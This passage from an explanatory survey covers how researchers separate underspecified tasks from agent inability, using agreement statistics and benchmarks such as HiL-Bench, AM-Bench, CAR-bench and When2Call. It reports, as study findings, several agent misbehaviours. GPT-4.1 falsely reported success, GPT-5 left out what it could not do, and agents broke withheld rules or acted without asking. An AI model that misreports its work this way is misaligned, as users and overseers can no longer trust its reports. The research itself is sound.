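Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In the example, kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44. If both people had marked half the tasks as unclear, with the same 90% agreement, kappa would have been 0.80. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. For graded scales, a weighted version of Cohen's kappa treats a 1 against a 2 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 3. On OpenAI's scale, however, the difference between 1 and 2 decided whether a task stayed in the benchmark.

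Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported Fleiss' kappa for a set of labels that has separate categories for missing information and missing ability. They were developing AgentAsk, a module for systems in which several agents pass work to each other. It checks each message and can put a clarifying question to one of the agents. To find out what goes wrong, annotators with expertise in such systems went through 824 execution logs and labelled the messages between agents. They sorted the errors into four types:

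| Type of error | What goes wrong | Share of errors | Resolved by a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The message omits a detail, such as a unit or a condition | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Signal corruption | A wrong fact or faulty result passes to the next agent | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Referential drift | Agents use the same words for different things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | An agent gets work that its role doesn't equip it for | 6.8% | 49.5% |

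The last column comes from later experiments with AgentAsk on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. It fits the idea that a question can supply a missing fact more easily than a missing skill. But "resolved" means only that no further question was needed at that point, and the agents may still have got the task wrong. Questions resolved half of the capability gaps, perhaps because another agent in these systems had the right skill and the question redirected the work to it.

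The 6.8% figure probably understates how often agents lacked ability. An agent that makes a mistake with units and passes on the result has a capability gap in the ordinary sense, but the error would count as signal corruption under this scheme.

The annotators labelled and cross-checked the messages in several rounds, settled their differences, and reached a kappa of 0.84. That is high, but if it was calculated after those discussions, it overstates how well people would agree when working alone. A high overall kappa can also hide disagreement about a rare category. Suppose two annotators use the four labels in the proportions shown in the table. A kappa of 0.84 then means that they agree on about 89% of the errors. The disagreements over the other 11% could all involve capability gaps, in which case, of the errors one annotator called a capability gap, the other would give the same label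 to fewer than one in five. There's no sign that this happened, but ruling it out would take a separate agreement figure for each category.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. If three people all know only one film of *The Jungle Book*, they will all agree that the question about the snake is clear, even though it could refer to another film.

### What disagreement can mean

If two competent people interpret a request differently, the request is ambiguous, and averaging their judgments would discard useful evidence of that. But annotators may also disagree because one of them knows too little. A developer new to a project might call a report vague because it mentions an unfamiliar component, while a maintainer would immediately know what to do.

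Ratings alone can't show whether a task is unclear or an annotator lacked the skill to understand it. If three developers rate a report 0, 0 and 2, the third may have noticed a second reading that the others missed, or may not have known enough to follow the report. OpenAI's rule of taking the worst rating would score the report 2 in either case, while a majority vote would score it 0.

Developers' written explanations are more useful than their confidence ratings. OpenAI required explanations of at least 100 characters and asked for references to specific files, functions or lines of code. Readers can then tell whether a developer found a sentence that allows two different fixes, which is an ambiguity in the task, or couldn't follow the module, which reflects the developer's own limits. OpenAI also asked developers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, but a developer who has thought of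 only one reading may be very sure of it.

Another option is to give the annotators more knowledge and see whether they still disagree. If they disagreed because some of them didn't know the project, a few more hours with the code or a conversation with a maintainer should resolve the disagreement. If the request is ambiguous, they should still disagree, and may even find more readings. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI similarly gave AI agents access to each project's code so that they could separate true underspecification from ambiguity that nearby code or the project's conventions would resolve. Anthropic makes much the same distinction in its post on trustworthy agents, between gaps that an agent can fill through research and questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer.

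Annotators have to guess what the user had in mind, but sometimes the user's later messages reveal it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* compared the first and final versions of queries that three junior researchers gave a research agent over two weeks. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final query contained something the first lacked. Two of the paper's authors coded these additions independently, then resolved their differences by discussion. The first query lacked a limit on scope in 45% of the pairs, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%, and some first queries lacked more than one of these.

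These labels are based on what users did, so they depend less on an annotator's imagination. But the researchers reworded their queries after reading the agent's first answer, and some of what they added may be things they learned from that answer or decided they wanted because of it. In that case, the first query would have been a complete statement of what they wanted at the time.

### Labels made by language models

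Language models can label far more cases than people can. They can also run the tests or study dozens of failed attempts, which an annotator with many tasks may not have time to do. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, AI agents investigated the same 286 suspicious tasks as the engineers, each several times, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. When the process assigned a type of fault to a task, the engineers' judgements overlapped with that assignment in 74% of cases.

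The engineers differed systematically from the agents. They were more likely to call a task broken and to find several things wrong with it. In 9.4% of the benchmark, they judged the main fault to be tests that let incomplete solutions pass, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the automated filter had flagged, so neither figure includes any type of fault the filter overlooked.

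Model judgments are more reliable when a person has already supplied the right answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether other models' answers matched human reference answers, and in a small manual check, 97% of its verdicts were correct. Judging why an agent stopped is harder because there is usually no reference answer to compare with.

When Anthropic studied why Claude Code stops, it used Claude instead of human annotators to label the reasons. Claude read each pause and the surrounding conversation, then grouped similar reasons, and staff merged some of the groups and edited their names. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they could check Claude's classifications only against internal data, where they had any. If Claude misses a second possible meaning of a request while working on it, it could also miss it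 when labelling the conversation.

Such labels can be biased in one direction. In the same study, Claude judged whether a person was involved in each action an agent took. A manual check showed that it was nearly always right when it found nobody involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. If Claude were similarly biased towards blaming vague requests, or towards excusing its own lack of skill, the shares it reported would be off by an unknown amount, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

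Some of the findings would be hard to interpret even if every label were right. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Complex tasks leave more details open, but they also demand more skill, so either could explain the pattern. Anthropic also had Claude classify why users interrupted the agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide "missing technical context or corrections". That category combines information the agent hadn't been given with corrections, which can include fixes to its own mistakes.

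## Withholding and restoring information to find the cause

Annotators can only judge whether a task leaves out something important, but researchers can test it by giving an agent the missing detail and seeing whether it then succeeds. If it does, the lack of that detail had stopped it. If it still fails, the agent lacks the skill to do the task, and the missing detail may or may not have been an obstacle too.

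### The logic of the test

To test the dermatitis agent, a researcher would add "at diagnosis" to the question and check whether the agent now returns the right total. In practice, researchers usually work the other way round. They start with a complete task, remove something from it, and have the agent attempt both versions. That way, they know exactly what is missing and already have a correct result to compare with. There are four possible outcomes:

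| | Succeeds on the complete task | Fails on the complete task |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds on the incomplete task** | The gap was harmless for this agent | Luck, or the extra detail got in the way |
| **Fails on the incomplete task** | The gap caused the failure | The agent lacks the skill, and the gap may matter too |

When an agent fails both with and without the missing detail, the test can't show whether the detail mattered. For example, an agent that can't link the table of patients to the table of diagnoses will fail even if it is told which age the user means. Testing a more skilled agent may help. If that agent succeeds only when given the detail, the weaker agent faces two obstacles, the missing detail and its own lack of skill.

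Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a failure followed by a success could be luck. Researchers therefore compare success rates over many runs or tasks. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks when details are missing and 60% of the same tasks when they are restored. The 40-point gain is a net effect. If the agent solved some tasks only when the details were missing, the missing details caused failure in more than 40% of tasks.

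That assumption is usually reasonable, but more information can do harm. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), one model questions a simulated developer and writes up the answers, and another turns the write-up into a formal specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the specification, allowing the first model up to ten questions lowered the success rate. The write-up may have introduced errors. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in software work, found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew.

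### Trivia questions with the reading spelled out

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* applied the test to trivia questions from AmbigQA. For example, "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has two answers, Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour. The researchers picked one reading at random and scored the model's answer to the original question against it. Then they asked the model the question again with that reading spelled out. They call the second condition the disambiguation oracle, because it gives the model the information that a perfect clarifying question would have obtained.

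Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.1% of the original questions correctly and 68.7% of the disambiguated ones. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved only from 33.1% to 33.7%, so ambiguity explains almost none of its failures, and asking the user what they meant would have helped very little. The other four models gained between 0.5 and 4.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of ambiguity, because 41.5% of the questions had only one reading and were the same in both conditions. If scores on those questions didn't change, the gain on the ambiguous ones was about 16 points for Gemini and 1 point for Qwen3-8B.

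A wrong answer to a disambiguated question doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. Gemini's answers fitted the specified reading in 68.7% of cases and at least one annotated reading in 74.2%, so in 5.5% of cases it answered a reading that the question had ruled out. The researchers suggest that models sometimes favour a prominent interpretation so strongly that they ignore the added detail, perhaps because they don't know the answer to the specified one. Errors in AmbigQA's labels could also make a correct answer look wrong in either condition.

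### How HiL-Bench works

An agent with a long task faces a harder problem than a model answering trivia, because it may not discover what information is missing until it has started work. HiL-Bench tests how agents handle this problem. Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI took 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD, a collection of questions that require a database query. Annotators then added gaps to each task and recorded the correct resolution for each gap. Elfeki and colleagues call these gaps blockers, because the agent has to resolve every one to do the task correctly. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 blockers, an average of 3.8 each.

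Missing information accounts for 42% of the blockers. For example, one database question refers to "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a question about "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

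Each blocker must meet seven criteria. It must be realistic, prevent a correct result, have one exact resolution, and fit naturally into the task. Resolving it must not give away another blocker. The agent must not be able to find the resolution in anything it can read, and there must be too many possible answers to guess. Common defaults such as three retries or port 8080 don't qualify, since an experienced developer would try them anyway. This addresses a problem in many similar benchmarks, where a stronger agent can fill the gap on its own.

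Two checks on the finished tasks work by withholding and restoring information. For the necessity check, models attempt the tasks without being able to ask anyone, and their pass rate must be 5% or lower. For the sufficiency check, they get all the resolutions at the start, and at least one model's pass rate must approach 90%. With the necessity check alone, a task could qualify just by being too hard. The sufficiency check guards against this, but it requires only one capable model, so others may still lack the skill.

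In the main experiment, the agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human, and a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers in place of a human. The model compares each question with the registered blockers and returns the resolution if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". When Elfeki and colleagues checked the model against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. If a question covers several blockers, the model resolves only one, so the agent can't resolve them all at once by asking for every missing detail.

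### Ask-F1 and the results

An agent could find most of the blockers by asking about everything, which would be slower for the user than doing the work. HiL-Bench therefore combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

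Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is $2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80 / 0.88$, or about 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall is 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its precision, recall and Ask-F1 would all have been 80%.

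Task success is measured by pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. The results for four models from early 2026 were:

| Domain and model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Databases** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% |
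| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% |

(The software Ask-F1 scores are a few points lower than the formula gives for the recall and precision shown, perhaps because of how the researchers averaged over tasks.)

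Every model scored 53 to 82 points lower when it had to ask. The benchmark's design makes this drop especially large because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task, so an agent that is moderately good at asking questions can still have a low pass rate. For example, an agent that resolved each of four blockers 62% of the time, independently of the others, would resolve all four in only about 15% of attempts.

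Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page has a leaderboard that combines both domains and appears to report pass@3 scores. As of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Their margins of error are about four points, so their order is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.0%.

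Part of this rise may come from changes in how Scale runs the benchmark. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3%, but the text on the same page gives 24% without explaining the difference. Even the higher score is only about half of what the leaders now get. The leaderboard doesn't include scores with full information, so readers can't tell how much of Claude Fable 5.2's 23% failure rate comes from unresolved blockers and how much from a lack of skill.

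### Dividing up one model's failures

For older models, the scores with full information let us roughly divide the failures by cause. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 12% of the software tasks when it had to ask and 69% with full information. If restoring information never hurts, unresolved gaps caused 57 points of its 88% failure rate, and the other 31 points would have remained even with full information. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives 81 points from unresolved gaps and 12 that would have remained.

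The division changes if restoring information can cause failures. Let $x$ be the percentage of tasks that Opus 4.6 solved when it had to ask but failed with full information. Unresolved gaps account for $57 + x$ points and the remaining failures for $31 - x$. Because $x$ can't be larger than the 12% of tasks that it solved by asking, the gaps account for between 57 and 69 points, which is the larger part in every case.

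Every task in HiL-Bench contains blockers, so the 31 points represent tasks that were unclear and that the agent also failed when they were made clear. Faulty hidden tests may explain some of these failures, but not all. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 88% of the same tasks with full information, so on at least 19% of the tasks, Gemini succeeded and Opus 4.6 failed. Luck may explain some of these differences, but most probably reflect a difference in skill.

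The 57 points are harder to interpret. An agent that gets full information at the start doesn't have to notice a gap, work out what to ask, or fit a late answer into half-finished work. Opus 4.6 resolved only 35.8% of the software blockers, so it often failed before it had an answer to use. But noticing a gap takes skill too. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases or their documentation, its recall fell from 63% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only through exploration. Under this test, these failures count as problems with the task, although an agent better at exploring might have found the gap and asked about it.

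Researchers can separate some of these steps by supplying the answer partway through a run. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) uses this design on 84 incomplete tasks, adding the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the run. The agent doesn't need to notice the gap or ask, so if it does worse than when it has full information from the start, the delay is the cause.

The split between 57 and 31 points also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. They picked tasks that strong models could solve with full information, so that lack of skill wouldn't confuse the results. On harder tasks, the same agents would have more failures that no answer from a user could fix.

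### Sorting harmful gaps from harmless ones

HiL-Bench relied on people to write its gaps. *LHAW* creates them automatically and uses the results of agents' runs to decide which ones matter. A language model first divides a complete task into separate pieces of information. It gives each piece a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the agent would fail without it) and another for guessability. The most promising pieces to remove are those with the highest value of

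$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

A crucial detail that the agent has some chance of guessing might score 1 for importance and 0.5 for guessability, and get a priority of 0.5. The model can then delete the detail, replace it with a vague reference such as "the file", or use a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". Vague wording can cause more trouble than deletion, because agents often make a confident but wrong assumption about what "the file" means, while an omission may be easier to notice. The published benchmark uses only deletion and consists of 285 incomplete versions of office, software and tool-use tasks.

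These scores are only predictions, so agents then attempt each incomplete task several times. *LHAW* compares the end states of the runs (which parts of the task each one got right) to classify each gap as benign, divergent or outcome-critical. A gap is outcome-critical if it makes every run fail.

If every run fails in the same way, however, the deletion may have produced a different but clear task. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users". An agent that lists everyone has done what the new request asks, but it fails the original test. A language model looks for such cases so that the researchers can discard them. Otherwise, *LHAW* would have counted them as failures to ask for clarification, even though the requests were clear. In the office tasks, 18 of 233 candidates were of this kind.

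The tool-use tasks come from a benchmark called MCP-Atlas, and each complete task has one incomplete version, so the scores are easy to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 complete tasks. It solved 47 of the incomplete ones without help and 78 when it could question a simulated user who had the original instructions. The perfect score on the complete tasks was guaranteed, because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had each solved at least once in three attempts. Some of these tasks were probably borderline, and Opus 4.5 might have failed them on another try even with full information.

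Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't used to select these tasks, so its results are a fairer test. It solved 87% of the complete tasks, 39% of the incomplete ones without asking, and 71% of the incomplete ones when it could ask. Without asking, then, it failed 61% of the incomplete tasks. If extra information never hurts, those 61 percentage points divide into 32 that it solved by asking, 16 that it would have solved with full information but didn't solve by asking, and 13 that it would have failed even with full information. The 16 points are failures to get or use an available answer.

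Success depended heavily on the type of information missing. Opus 4.5 solved 37% of the tasks with a missing constraint, such as a threshold or time limit, and 41% of those with a missing input, such as the name of a file. It solved 92% of those with missing background context, whether or not it could ask questions. *LHAW* removes information only from the instructions, so agents can sometimes find it elsewhere, for instance by listing the contents of a folder.

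### Missing goals, context and constraints

A pass rate doesn't show how a gap made an agent fail. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, studied this in 48 tasks, such as setting file permissions, scheduling meetings and compiling sales reports. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context includes the inputs and tools the agent should use, so the category is broader than in *LHAW*. The researchers combined five models with four harnesses, the software that runs a model in a loop and manages its tools. They ran every combination three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in total.

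Completion means the agent did the work, and compliance means it kept to the constraints in the complete version, even if it never saw them. Success requires both. The last column shows how much text the models processed, in thousands of tokens (short chunks of text).

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127 |
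| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138 |

Agents with an unclear goal mostly failed to finish, but they seldom broke a rule. Agents with unclear context also finished less often and used the most resources, probably because they spent time finding and comparing possible sources. Agents with missing constraints finished about as often as those with full information, but every finished run broke a rule that the researchers had withheld, so completion rates alone would have made this gap look harmless.

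Since compliance was 98.7% when the rules were stated, lack of skill can hardly explain the 4.7%. But some of the incomplete versions did more than remove a rule. The complete version of a scheduling task prohibits the agent from opening protected profiles and validation material. The version without constraints drops the prohibition and also tells the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". The fall in compliance therefore reflects this added instruction as well as the missing rule.

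How often the agents asked for information also didn't match how much its absence hurt them. They asked in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal but in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints, even though no agent succeeded without the constraints. A missing goal leaves an agent with no obvious next step, but it can keep working without a constraint and may never notice that one is missing.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if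 it had known from the start. Even so, with missing goals it recovers only 24 of the 64 percentage points that the agents lost, and in most of the other runs they never asked.

### Why counting questions isn't enough

How often an agent asks depends heavily on its instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks on commercial coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. With its default settings, Codex asked an average of 0.5 questions per attempt and had a pass@3 of 7%. The researchers then gave it a custom question tool and much stronger instructions, which said that it had to ask, that it would fail if it didn't, and that it shouldn't rely on answers implied by the code. With these changes, Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt, and its pass@3 rose to 53%.

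The model was the same throughout, so its programming skill hadn't changed, and the tasks had the same kind of gaps. Codex often met unclear tasks and could recognise the gaps, though an observer who saw only the default runs might have concluded otherwise. The same approach took Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, only from 3% to 15%. Trinh and colleagues found that it kept relying on its own inferences even when it was explicitly told to ask.

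Two of the other benchmarks also show how much the setting affects how often a model asks for help. In 300 attempts at the MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when *LHAW* described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help, but 124 when the user was a busy executive. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for information in 3% of its runs on incomplete tasks in the OpenClaw harness and 47% in the NullClaw harness.

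An agent may not ask for help even when it has no usable task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through a run and explicitly allowed the model to ask a question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still took an action in 81% of its responses in a simulated household and 95% in a simulated online shop. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next step, compared with 28.9% when it still had a choice to make. For instance, after picking up a book and walking to a shelf, an agent might put the book on the shelf without knowing whether anyone wanted it there.

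Counting only the questions that match a registered blocker is an improvement, but the rest are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions per software task in HiL-Bench, and about 3.4 of them got the reply "irrelevant question". The judge gives that reply to questions that are on the right topic but too broad to isolate the gap, questions about real gaps that the annotators didn't register, questions the agent could have answered from the code, and requests for help with the programming. Only some of these suggest a lack of skill, so low precision doesn't measure a capability gap. To measure one, someone would have to read the rejected questions and sort them by what the agent was trying to find out.

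### Asking on clear tasks

Every task in HiL-Bench contains blockers, so an agent that always assumes something is missing has an advantage. The instructions that helped Codex would presumably produce many needless questions on complete tasks. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to clarify, tests them on both complete and incomplete instructions. It found that methods that ask about equally often on incomplete instructions can differ substantially in how well they distinguish those instructions from complete ones.

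A cleaner test of whether lack of skill leads agents to ask would be to give them fully specified tasks of increasing difficulty. The user would have nothing to clarify, so if agents asked more as the tasks got harder, the difficulty would have to be the reason. If they didn't, a question about an underspecified task would be better evidence that the agent had noticed a gap. No published benchmark seems to have measured exactly this, but some data are relevant.

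Anthropic's figures on how often Claude Code asks come from real use, where harder requests may also be less complete. AM-Bench includes complete tasks, and Huang and colleagues break down the results for one combination, GLM-5.3 running in Codex. On complete tasks, it followed the rules but didn't finish in 19 of 141 runs, and it had asked for information in only one of those. When the goal was missing, it followed the rules but didn't finish in 112 runs, and it had asked in 55 of those. This suggests that missing information prompted its questions far more than difficulty did. But 19 runs is a small sample, and an agent that doesn't realise it has failed has no reason to ask for help.

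The harness also affects how often agents ask for information on complete tasks. With the same models and instructions, agents asked in about 6 percentage points more of these runs in NullClaw than in the other three harnesses. Any test of difficulty would therefore have to keep the harness fixed.

Agents also ask about things other than missing requirements. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users put 74 web-browsing tasks into their own words, and nine models carried out the requests. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had omitted. Agents may have asked some of the other questions because they found the task difficult, but some may have been sensible requests for confirmation, since a user might want to approve an email before it goes out.

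Li and colleagues also ran each model on all 74 tasks with the original, complete instructions. Counting the questions each model asked in those runs, and grouping them by how often other models solved the same task, would come much closer to the missing control.

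## Benchmarks that mix unclear requests with requests the agent cannot carry out

An agent that always assumes something is missing has an advantage on HiL-Bench, but not on a benchmark that also includes clear tasks and impossible ones. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) contains 3,652 questions for agents with software tools. Some are complete, some lack a detail, and some require things the available tools can't do. An agent that asked for more information every time would be right on 29%, and one that always declined would be right on 35%. To score higher, an agent has to respond differently to a missing detail and a missing tool, and researchers can count how often it confuses the two.

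### Ambiguity and missing tools in a car

Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, tested agents as voice assistants in a simulated car. The agent has 58 tools, for things like navigation, windows and email, and must follow 19 rules. A language model plays the driver. There are 100 ordinary tasks, 50 ambiguous ones, and 90 that the researchers made impossible by removing a tool, one of a tool's settings or a piece of data that a tool normally returns. (The public version has since grown from 240 tasks to 254.)

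On the benchmark's website, Kirmayr and colleagues show how one request can become all three kinds of task. In the ordinary version, the driver asks the agent to open the sunroof halfway, and the rules require it to check the weather and open the sunshade too. In the impossible version, the agent has no tool for opening the sunshade, so it should tell the driver it can't open the sunroof. In the ambiguous version, the driver doesn't say how far to open the sunroof. The agent should look up the driver's saved preference, which is 50%. It should ask the driver only if several options remain after it checks the rules, the preferences and the state of the car.

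An agent fails an ambiguous task if it guesses wrong or asks for something it could have looked up. It passes an impossible task if it says what it can't do. The model playing the driver is told what is missing and judges whether the agent has done this. An agent that asks about everything therefore fails many of the ambiguous tasks, and one that declines everything fails all the ordinary ones.

Each agent attempted every task three times. In the table, the first figure is pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts, and the second is pass@3, the share solved in at least one.

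| Model | Ordinary task | Missing tool or data | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% / 93% | 48% / 71% | 46% / 68% |
| GPT-5 | 66% / 88% | 60% / 82% | 36% / 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% / 85% | 57% / 81% | 42% / 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% / 69% | 31% / 45% | 22% / 46% |

GPT-5 solved 68% of the ambiguous tasks at least once but only 36% every time, so it could solve many of them, but not reliably. An observer who saw only one failed attempt could easily have concluded that the agent couldn't do the task.

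The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because an agent can pass an impossible task without completing anything. Comparing models within a column is safer. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about equally often on ordinary tasks (76% and 77% of attempts). GPT-5 did better when a tool or data was missing (74% against 63%), while Opus 4.5 did better on ambiguous requests (56% against 46%). Handling ambiguity and admitting inability therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, and a single score for deferral would hide the difference. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only 50 ambiguous tasks. Mistakes by the simulated driver also caused some of the failures. Over five runs, they caused all of GPT-5's failures on 8 of the 90 impossible tasks and 4 of the 50 ambiguous ones.

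Kirmayr and colleagues reviewed failures by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on tasks where the results were inconsistent or consistently bad. On ambiguous tasks, about 90% of GPT-5's failures were premature actions. In one, the driver said "Turn on the fan", and the agent found no saved preference and chose level 1 without asking. But the category also includes cases where the agent questioned the driver before checking the car, so it covers both failing to ask and asking too early.

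On impossible tasks, GPT-4.1 falsely reported success in about 40% of its failures. In one case it had no tool for the sunshade, so it opened the sunroof and reported that the sunshade was open. GPT-5 more often didn't mention what it couldn't do (about 70%). For example, the rules require the agent to close any window more than 20% open before it turns on the air conditioning. GPT-5 couldn't see the position of one rear window, but it closed the driver's window, turned on the air conditioning and didn't mention the rear window.

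The rear window example also shows that the benchmark's two categories overlap. CAR-bench counts the missing reading as a limit of the agent, but the driver could have supplied it by looking over their shoulder. Asking the driver would have solved the problem, as it would for an unclear request.

### What written guidance changed

In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved CAR-bench scores without retraining the model. TRACE has one model read records of an agent's successes and failures and write short guides to particular operations, such as controlling the exterior lights. The guides give rules for using tools and list mistakes to avoid. The agent picks the relevant guides afresh at every turn of the conversation. Wu and colleagues built the guides from GPT-5.5's attempts and gave the same ones to GLM-5.2, an open model. The table shows pass^3 without and with the guides. Some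 of the figures are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| Type of task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with TRACE | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 with TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67% | 95% | 76% | 90% |
| Missing tool or data | 73% | 94% | 64% | 81% |
| Ambiguous | 39% | 95% | 48% | 84% |

The largest gains were on ambiguous tasks. When a driver asked GPT-5.5 to turn on "the beams" in the dark, the unaided model switched on the low beams without checking anything. With the guides, it checked the lights first, saw that the low beams were already on, inferred that the driver meant the high beams and asked for confirmation. On a task with no control for the fan speed, the unaided model turned on the window defroster, skipped the fan setting that the rules required and reported success. With the guides, it declined and named the missing control.

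These gains overstate what TRACE would do on new tasks, because Wu and colleagues developed the guides on the same public tasks they used for the table. The organisers of the CAR-bench challenge ran TRACE on 30 hidden tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pass^3 rose from 50% to 70% (15 tasks to 21), and the estimated cost of each attempt rose from $0.17 to $0.27. Hidden tasks are a better test of TRACE, but 30 is a small sample, and the published result doesn't report the gains on ambiguous and impossible tasks separately.

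### Asking for a detail or saying it can't be done

The results in *When2Call* show how often an agent asks a question when it should admit a limitation, which CAR-bench scores don't show. Ross and colleagues started from a set of tool-use questions written by people. To create unclear requests, they had a language model rewrite an original question without one detail that the tool needs. To create requests that the agent should decline, they had the model write a new question that is on a related subject but that the tool can't answer. For instance, an agent that can look up student records might get a question about grades.

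The agent chooses among four responses, which are to call a tool, ask for more information, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong because every question needs a tool. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, made these choices:

| Correct response | Called a tool | Asked a question | Said it couldn't | Answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | 1,116 | 167 | 1 | 11 |
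| Ask a question | 365 | 684 | 1 | 12 |
| Say it can't | 478 | 599 | 56 | 162 |

The model often treated impossible tasks as unclear, but almost never the reverse. It asked a question on 599 of the 1,295 tasks that no available tool could do (46%), but said it couldn't answer on only one of the 1,062 tasks with a missing detail. An observer who saw it ask a question would therefore have learned little about the cause. Of its 1,450 questions, 47% came on tasks with a missing detail, 41% on impossible tasks and 12% on tasks with nothing wrong. Those shares depend on the mix of tasks, and if fewer had been impossible, a larger share of the questions would have come on tasks with a missing detail.

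Some of the 599 questions may have been sensible. When Ross and colleagues checked 50 of the "can't answer" items by hand, 6 used vague terms or referred to something the user had never mentioned, so a person might also have asked what the user meant. But those 6 are only 12% of the sample, too few to account for a 46% rate. The format may also have affected the result, because the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to four prewritten responses instead of letting it write its own.

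Other models failed differently. Llama 3.1 70B seldom confused the two kinds of deferral because it rarely used either. It called a tool on 1,030 of the 1,295 tasks it couldn't do and asked a question on only 115.

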